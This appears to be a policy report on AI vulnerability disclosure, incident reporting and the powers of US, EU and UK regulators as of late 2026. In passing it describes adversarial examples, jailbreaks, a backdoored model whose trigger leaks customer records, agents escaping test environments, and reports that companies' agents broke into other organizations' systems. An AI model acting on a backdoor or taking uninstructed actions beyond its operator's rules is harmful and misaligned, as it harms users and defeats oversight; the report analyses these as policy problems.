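For most of VINCE's history, CISA sponsored it and CERT/CC hosted it. On September 17, 2026, CISA launched VINCE-NT, a replacement that it hosts and manages itself. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that CISA planned to move active cases to it within weeks and leave old case data in the original system. Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it through VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts reports through the original system.

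A researcher therefore has to know which organization she needs, and many AI researchers have barely heard of either. The change also gives more work to an agency that has lost staff, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. CISA's place in AI policy is uncertain too. It was missing from the White House's new AI task force in November, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

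### A flaw with nobody to notify

VU#425163, one of CERT/CC's published AI cases, shows how coordination can fail even when the coordinator is willing. It concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and gradient descent, the method usually used to train them. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong the model's answers are, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats this many times. An attacker can use the same calculation to find small changes to the input that would increase the error, without changing the weights. The result, called an adversarial example, might be a photograph that looks normal to a person but that the model gives whatever label the attacker chose.

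According to CERT/CC, all classifiers trained with gradient descent are vulnerable, so it had no single supplier to ask for a patch. Another paper from the researchers who defined gradient descent wouldn't fix anyone's product. The companies that used such models were the right people to contact, but CERT/CC had no way of identifying them all, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a product contains such a model. CERT/CC could still describe the problem publicly. It concluded that the traditional approach, which relies on the supplier to fix its own product, may not suit some AI flaws.

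This is an extreme case. A jailbreak that works on six companies' chatbots is easier to handle, because the companies are well known and each can change its own filters. The backdoored customer-service model falls in between, because the hub can take down the file even if nobody can trace the fine-tuner.

CERT/CC's other lessons come mostly from older technology. It often deals with suppliers that aren't ready for a vulnerability report, either because they are small and new or because their engineers specialize in something other than internet security. Some react with emotions that CERT/CC compares to the stages of grief. CERT/CC also found that makers of internet-connected devices badly underestimated attackers, and it expects AI companies to do the same.

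Its experience with fixes may also apply to generative AI. Suppliers of online services can usually fix a flaw for most customers quickly, while a device may need a firmware update or physical replacement. Hosted chatbots resemble online services, but open-weight models are closer to devices, since the developer can publish corrected weights but can't install them on anyone's machine.

### One report for many recipients

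FLARE-AI is an attempt to spare the researcher most of the form-filling. Its creators released it on July 1, 2026, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. These included developers' own programs, Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws (0DIN), and public collections such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and AIAAIC, which records AI incidents. Longpre and colleagues found large differences:

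| System | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Sharing or coordination | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google AI bounty | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| OpenAI (content reports) | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | No | Yes | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | Yes | 53 |
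| AVID | No | Yes | No | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | No | 19 |
| AIAAIC | No | Yes | No | 10 |
| OECD monitor | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Cooperation is probably less common than the last figure suggests, because three of the eight are developers' own programs and the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The CISA row describes a form for security incidents, not VINCE, and Anthropic has since closed its unpaid program on HackerOne to new reports.

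Short forms often leave out details the recipient needs, though people may abandon long ones. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and where. A model may behave differently on its own website than inside another company's product, and local laws differ. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which a coordinator would want to know early on.

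Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Academics were the largest group, with 14, followed by AI developers' staff, with nine. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the parts that confused them. This was a reasonable test of the form, but it couldn't show whether the reports would lead to repairs.

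The finished form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The researcher with the email attack would answer no, yes and no, and would then reach a question about how an attacker might use the flaw. If the answer to the third question is yes, the normal process stops and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence can be a crime. Few of the older systems gave guidance on this.

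A person reporting a flaw must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the products named. The person can download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to their choice of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves looking for unpatched flaws.

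After four companies receive the same report, someone still has to get them to agree on a publication date and check whether other companies have the flaw. FLARE-AI's connection to VINCE is especially useful here because CERT/CC and a related AI response team review the reports that arrive there and, where they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without looking for it in others. CERT/CC can check other systems and assign CVE identifiers, although many flaws in model behavior wouldn't qualify for one. A reporter who wants CISA to act may now need to file with VINCE-NT as well.

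FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. When Zhu and colleagues announced it, the demonstration version could deliver reports to only a few organizations, and as of December 2026 there seem to be no public figures on how many people have used it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Taking part is voluntary for both reporters and recipients. The system doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators, so it isn't a way to comply with reporting laws.

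The most important omission for the AI supply chain is support for flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or a hosted model inside another product. The team leaves this to future work. For now, a reporter could name the backdoored customer-service model and its hub, but she would have to find the models and products derived from it herself. The team also acknowledges that people could abuse easier delivery. For example, someone could use a chatbot to write a worthless report in a few minutes and send it to a dozen companies at once.

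### A clearinghouse for machine-found bugs

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a separate system for handling the surge of software bugs that AI models are finding, under an executive order from June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and companies can choose whether to participate. One aim is to stop several teams from scanning the same software while nobody looks at the rest.

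In August, CISA said that Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates, and that those meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Gold Eagle doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

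Industry had already started similar programs. Cybersecurity Dive describes Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and Athena, from the security company Chainguard and partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Both concentrate on open-source software, as Gold Eagle does. Unless the three programs share their findings, a volunteer maintainer could get a report of the same bug from each.

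Even good coordination may not lead to many more fixes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs than it could finish. He added that coordination doesn't supply the engineers or planned downtime needed to install fixes. This seems right for large organizations with long backlogs, but a maintainer who spends most of the week rejecting duplicate reports might still gain a lot if someone else did this.

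Gold Eagle could help with a bug in a model-loading library, since that is ordinary software. It seems much less suited to a jailbreak or a backdoored model, where the hard part is often deciding whether a vulnerability exists.

### Sharing in private

Some companies will describe an embarrassing failure to a closed group but not to the public. In January 2025, CISA wrote a voluntary playbook for such exchanges, aimed at members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with private companies and other governments. According to CISA (2025), the playbook explains how members can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections apply and what the agency does with the information.

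MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program, collects incident reports through ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. The form covers any AI system, but 15 of its 53 fields are required, which may discourage casual reporters. According to the FLARE-AI survey, ATLAS shares reports with other organizations but offers no public disclosure, while AVID does the reverse. A researcher who used only AVID could therefore warn the public without her report reaching the supplier.

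The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. It is an obvious place to discuss a jailbreak that works on several leading models. Developers might share reports within the Forum without leaving a public trace, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that they don't share them. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to check whether the others received the report.

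The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have ISACs, through which members warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan asked the White House's national cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to create one for AI security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

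The federal center doesn't appear to have opened since then, and there is no public information on who could join or who would pay for it. If it charged dues, as many ISACs do, the smallest AI companies might stay out. Another organization already uses the name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced that organization, which seems to have no connection with the federal plan.

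Legal risk also discourages sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle relies on, protects companies from some liability and antitrust claims when they exchange information about threats. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only through September 2026. If Congress didn't renew it again, companies have been sharing without that protection since October. ANCHOR-CI, a new federal forum for critical infrastructure, lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's security chief says members had relied on that protection to speak candidly. Some technology companies have also been reluctant to give sensitive information to the White House, which asked them about AI and cybersecurity in 2026 (TechTarget's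 *News brief*).

The newest proposal tries to combine confidentiality with wider membership. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organizations that Nvidia helped bring together published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, investigate them together and publish general lessons, and no single vendor could control the findings. Krell, who criticized Gold Eagle, prefers this idea. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes a report when an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. SAFE's backers have invited others to help write its rules.

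Whether a private group is good enough depends largely on who has to act. With a universal jailbreak, a few developers can train new filters, users can do very little, and publishing the prompt would mainly help attackers. A private group works well in that case if every developer with the weakness belongs to it, but smaller companies and open-weight developers may not. Even then, researchers can't see whether anyone is working on the problem, so they can't judge when it is safe to publish.

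When a library is faulty, a public warning works better than notice to a closed group. Thousands of companies need to update, and no group will include them all. Members could be safe weeks before the small company with the customer-service agent hears about the flaw. The SAFE draft rightly calls for timely notice to any affected organization. But nobody keeps a register of who runs which model or library, so even a coordinator willing to warn everyone can directly warn only the companies it knows about.

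## Which public bodies watch AI security, and what can they compel?

The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine those that refuse. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most other public bodies with expertise in AI security can only give advice or test models that developers choose to share.

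The table shows the most that each body can do to a private AI developer as of December 2026.

| Body | Strongest power over a developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Advise | Federal cybersecurity laws |
| ENISA (EU) | Advise | EU Cybersecurity Act |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Advise | Its position within the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| NIST and its AI center (US) | Test by agreement | Agreements with developers |
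| National Security Agency (US) | Test by agreement | Executive order of June 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test by agreement | Agreements with developers |
| FTC (US) | Demand information, seek an order to change, sometimes seek a fine | FTC Act |
| National authorities (EU) | Order changes and fine, each in its own field | AI Act and other EU laws |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Demand information, require changes, fine | AI Act |

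### Advice, and orders that bind only the government

Under a 2014 law, CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. On June 10, 2026, it issued one on which vulnerabilities to fix first. According to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, agencies may no longer rely mainly on a flaw's fixed severity score, and CISA connected the change with AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws. The directive may affect how soon a federal agency has to fix a faulty model-loading library, but it doesn't bind a private hospital running the same library.

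Since 2021, CISA has also been able to subpoena internet providers to learn who owns a vulnerable system, if the system seems to belong to critical infrastructure. That could help it warn a water company that had left an AI agent exposed to the internet, but it wouldn't let CISA make an AI developer explain how it checks its training data. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and EU institutions and runs a European vulnerability database. It also operates the platform where manufacturers file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, but national authorities enforce that law. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes guidance and helps victims of serious attacks. Neither agency can inspect an AI company or order it to fix a model.

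The British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. Under one of its 13 principles, which covers the supply chain, a company that adopts a poorly documented or poorly secured model should be able to justify the decision in writing. Had the small company with the customer-service agent followed the code, it would have had to explain why it trusted a fine-tuner known only by an account name, and it might have chosen another model as a result. ETSI, a European standards organization, has since based a technical standard on the code. That standard is also voluntary, but a bank could make meeting it a condition of its supplier contracts.

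The newest American advice, published by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) on October 16, 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a developer trains or tests an AI agent. The practices grew out of the AI Action Plan's instruction to include AI in the government's existing incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon had presented that task at a NIST event in May (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

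The practices fit an agent that escapes its test environment better than one built on a tampered model. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, whether through prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. When the customer-service agent reads its trigger and sends records to a stranger, it is following the attacker's instructions, so this would be an ordinary cyberattack.

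The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different investigations. After a control incident, engineers need to find out why the agent departed from its task, and after a backdoor attack they need to find out who altered the weights. But someone who sees customer records leaking can't tell at first which kind of incident it is. Several of the practices help with both, including giving an agent as little access as possible, being able to shut it down quickly and having a channel for outside reports.

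### Government tests need the developer's permission

A government can study an open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's help to test a hosted model thoroughly or to test any model before release.

In the United States, monitoring AI security is mainly the job of a small center at NIST. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the center test their models before and after release. The center can't make them delay a release or fix the problems it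 finds.

The center has lost two directors this year. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and in November the head of NIST was still serving as acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

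Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. If the center started publishing its results again, outside experts could check whether its conclusions followed from its tests, which could answer much of the criticism.

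The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It gained a larger role in testing through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process for examining the most capable models:

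1. A developer submits a model, and the government tests its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark.
2. If the model exceeds a threshold set by the NSA, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other selected organizations receive the model.
4. The developer and the government can choose those organizations together.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the reduction to 30 days because developers could test alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the process was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order forbids officials from treating it as authority to require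 licensing or approval.

It is hard to judge how well the process works because officials finalized it in August but still hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing which organizations get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its role in the process against companies it was in conflict with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* repeats his warning and gives a reason to take it seriously: the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn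 the label.

The benchmark measures how well a model could attack other systems, but not whether anyone has tampered with the model itself, which is an important limitation for supply chain security. A weak model with a backdoor in its weights could pass, while the NSA might spend a month on a powerful model that nobody had tampered with.

Tests of agents can also miss tampering. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent that booked the right flight might still have made a serious mistake along the way or sent the passenger's passport number to a stranger, and a tester who checked only the booking would pass it.

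Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer public record. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It also does research on the supply chain, including the data-poisoning experiment described earlier. But no law gives it access to a model, and it can't block a release. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institute could say so publicly and test the models the developer sold to the public.

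### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff.

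Under its charter, the group is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This could help the researcher in the earlier example, who had no single place to report a flaw that affected four companies. But the improvements must rely on powers agencies already have, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal account of the charter. The group can't give CISA power over a model hub, because that would take an act of Congress. Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

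The task force also follows up on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September and that Trump called "morally" binding. On December 3, task force members met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. The companies agreed that by the end of December they would announce a process for internal controls, meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House described no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord also provides for outside auditors, whose usefulness depends heavily on who chooses and pays them.

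Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry form a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises one for American stockbrokers. That organization can fine and expel its members, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. An AI version that companies could leave at will would be much weaker. Its members would also probably be large developers, since someone who uploads a backdoored model would have no reason to join.

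The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI across the department and recommends which to prioritize. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its focus on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Of the American bodies in this section, only the Justice Department can prosecute the person behind a malicious model, but investigators must first identify that person, who may be in another country.

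### What the FTC can force companies to reveal

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress wrote it long before computers existed, but the FTC has used it for years against companies that failed to protect their customers' data or lied about their security.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer. In the preceding months, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and the FTC confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also wanted some of the companies'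 marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Other companies are supposed to receive demands later.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. This process is slower than a police search, but an FTC demand is much stronger than anything CISA or CAISI can send. The FTC can demand internal emails about a safeguard that the developer knew was failing, which CAISI would see only if the developer agreed to share them.

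The FTC's power to punish is weaker than its power to investigate. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. However, the FTC generally can't fine a company for its first violation of the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually negotiates an order, or asks a judge for one, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. For example, the FTC accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its poor security. In 2025, GoDaddy paid no fine but accepted an order to run a proper security program and have an outsider assess it regularly.

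The FTC could use the same approach against an AI company that promised to check its suppliers and didn't. It could also make the accord's voluntary promises enforceable, since a company that announces a safeguard but doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers. The law firm WilmerHale seems to have similar risks in mind in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. The threat of enforcement could unfortunately lead to vaguer promises, because deception is harder to prove when a company says little about its security.

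It is too early to conclude much from the FTC's investigation, because the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Consumer protection law also covers only part of the problem. If a backdoored model leaks a manufacturer's designs, the victim is a business, so the case for FTC action is less obvious than if the model had leaked thousands of shoppers' addresses.

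The FTC's independence is another concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to keep America ahead in AI, so he might have to choose between punishing OpenAI and helping it stay ahead of Chinese competitors. He wouldn't necessarily choose badly, and the October demands came after his appointment to the task force. But closing the investigation without explanation would now look suspicious, even if it were the correct decision.

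State attorneys general can also sue AI companies under consumer protection laws, as eight did to OpenAI in October. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations after the November 2026 midterms. The committees can embarrass a company and write new laws, but they can't order it to fix a model.

### What the European Commission can force them to change

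Unlike the FTC, the Commission has a law written for AI. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over the developers, which it calls providers:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If the answers aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
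3. It can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access to the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a startup could in theory be fined more than its yearly income. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which should prevent this in practice.

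In August 2026, the month it gained these powers, the Commission sent requests for information about security practices. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a violation. A fine by December would have been very quick, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also protect trade secrets in the answers, so a developer might improve its security because of a request without the public learning what was wrong.

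The security duties apply to few models, because the Act requires developers to protect a model against attacks only if it poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which only large companies can afford. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of smaller models must document them and describe their training data, though those who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from much of the documentation.

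Each EU country appoints authorities to oversee most finished AI products. They can inspect systems, order corrections and impose fines, but the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act also takes effect that month, and it will require manufacturers to check the third-party components in their products, including free ones. For now, data protection authorities are often the most useful national bodies, because they can already fine a company that fails to secure personal data.

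### Who deals with a malicious model on a hub?

Suppose someone uploads the backdoored customer-service model again under a new account name. A researcher finds it, the hub doesn't answer her, and she asks a public body for help.

In the United States, no agency is responsible for monitoring AI security. If someone uploads a backdoored model to a model-sharing hub, CISA can contact the hub and warn likely users. The Justice Department can investigate the uploader. Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to charge someone who knowingly spread a harmful program, although a backdoor in a model's weights would be a new kind of case. The FTC could pursue the hub if it had lied about its scanning, but federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users upload. None of these agencies could order the hub to remove the model immediately.

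The EU handles this better, through the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. The researcher can send the hub a formal notice, and the hub must process it promptly and explain its decision. The hub can lose its protection from liability if it knows that the model is illegal and leaves it up. A national regulator supervises how the hub handles notices and can fine it. This is normally the regulator in the country where the hub has its main EU office or legal representative. The researcher still has to persuade the hub that the model is illegal, which should be easy for a file that installs a password stealer but harder for a backdoor in the weights.

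The Commission's AI Office would probably have no role. Under its guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model usually becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically takes far less. The base model's developer has its own duties, but they don't include finding and removing every malicious copy that other people make.

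The United Kingdom is closer to the American position. The NCSC runs a service that looks for malicious websites and asks their hosts to take them down. It could also ask a model hub to take down a model, and hosts often cooperate, but this would only be a request. The police can investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to supply programs intended for hacking. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to examine a model's weights, but it focuses on the most capable models and has no duty to investigate a small fine-tuned one.

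In all three places, authorities can most easily reach the company that used the model. It has an address, customers and a duty to protect their data. British and European data protection authorities could fine it, and the FTC could investigate it. The company may deserve some of the blame, since it gave the agent more access than it needed. But punishing it wouldn't remove the model from the hub, where hundreds of other companies might still download it.

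### One regulator or several?

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights in general, so its proposal goes well beyond security. Britain currently relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks' conduct.

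The malicious model is a good argument for the committee's idea of a single regulator. A bank, a clinic and an online shop might all build agents on the model, and each business's regulator would see only one strange case. None of those regulators supervises the hub that all three businesses used. A single regulator could connect the cases, demand the hub's records and warn everyone else who had downloaded the model. It would also give researchers one place to report a problem.

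A single regulator could also make better use of scarce experts. Few people can examine a model's weights for a hidden trigger, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. If a dozen regulators each hired one such person, they would compete with one another for staff, and none would have a second expert to check the first one's work.

One argument against creating a new AI regulator is that security depends heavily on what a product does. A medical regulator knows what happens to patients when a hospital switches off a system, which an AI specialist may not. Existing regulators also have legal powers they can use now, while a new one would need an act of Parliament, staff and probably several years. Their work could also overlap. If an AI agent leaked customer records, both the new regulator and the ICO might investigate, and the company could spend the first week answering two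 sets of questions.

There is also a case for keeping the AI Security Institute separate from any regulator Britain creates. Developers may show a tester more if it can't fine them for what it finds. In British aviation, one body investigates accidents to learn their causes, and another regulates airlines. However, accident investigators can legally demand evidence, while the institute has to ask, so copying the aviation system properly would mean giving the institute a right of access.

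A single regulator with a fixed budget, a director whom ministers can't dismiss at will and a legal duty to publish would probably be more independent than several bodies without these protections. Critics might also argue that a government could control one regulator more easily than ten, and the American center's troubles show how vulnerable a small body can be when it has no permanent leader and stops publishing. But dividing the work offers less protection than it seems to, because the heads of the FTC and the intelligence services already sit on the same White House task force.

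The best compromise may be to have one regulator for the parts that many industries share, mainly base models, hubs and hosting services, while existing regulators stay responsible for products. The EU has partly done this by giving general-purpose models to the Commission and most products to national authorities. But the backdoored model is too small for the Commission's rules and isn't a finished product, so a British version would also need to cover fine-tuned copies. It could make the hub responsible for acting on reports, which would avoid regulating every hobbyist.

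## Which AI security incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Laws written for AI require companies to report only a few kinds of security incident, mostly after someone has suffered serious harm. Laws on personal data and software security cover many more. As of December 2026, a company whose AI agent leaks customer records will probably have to tell a data protection authority but not a body that oversees AI.

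The table lists the main duties. All of them are law except those in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |
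| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No fixed limit in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA | Manufacturers must inform affected users |
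| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |
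| China's vulnerability rules | Suppliers of network products | Any vulnerability in the product | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Little before a fix exists |
| China's incident rules | Network operators | Incidents rated "relatively major" or worse | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace authorities, or sector regulators and police | Nothing automatically |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organizations that control personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Affected people hear if the risk is high |

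### Did the EU postpone Article 73?

Article 73 sets out the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table. The definition leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

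The duty in Article 73 was due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the EU's amendments to the AI Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force. They postpone three sections of the Act's third chapter, which delays the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date didn't move, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as applying since August.

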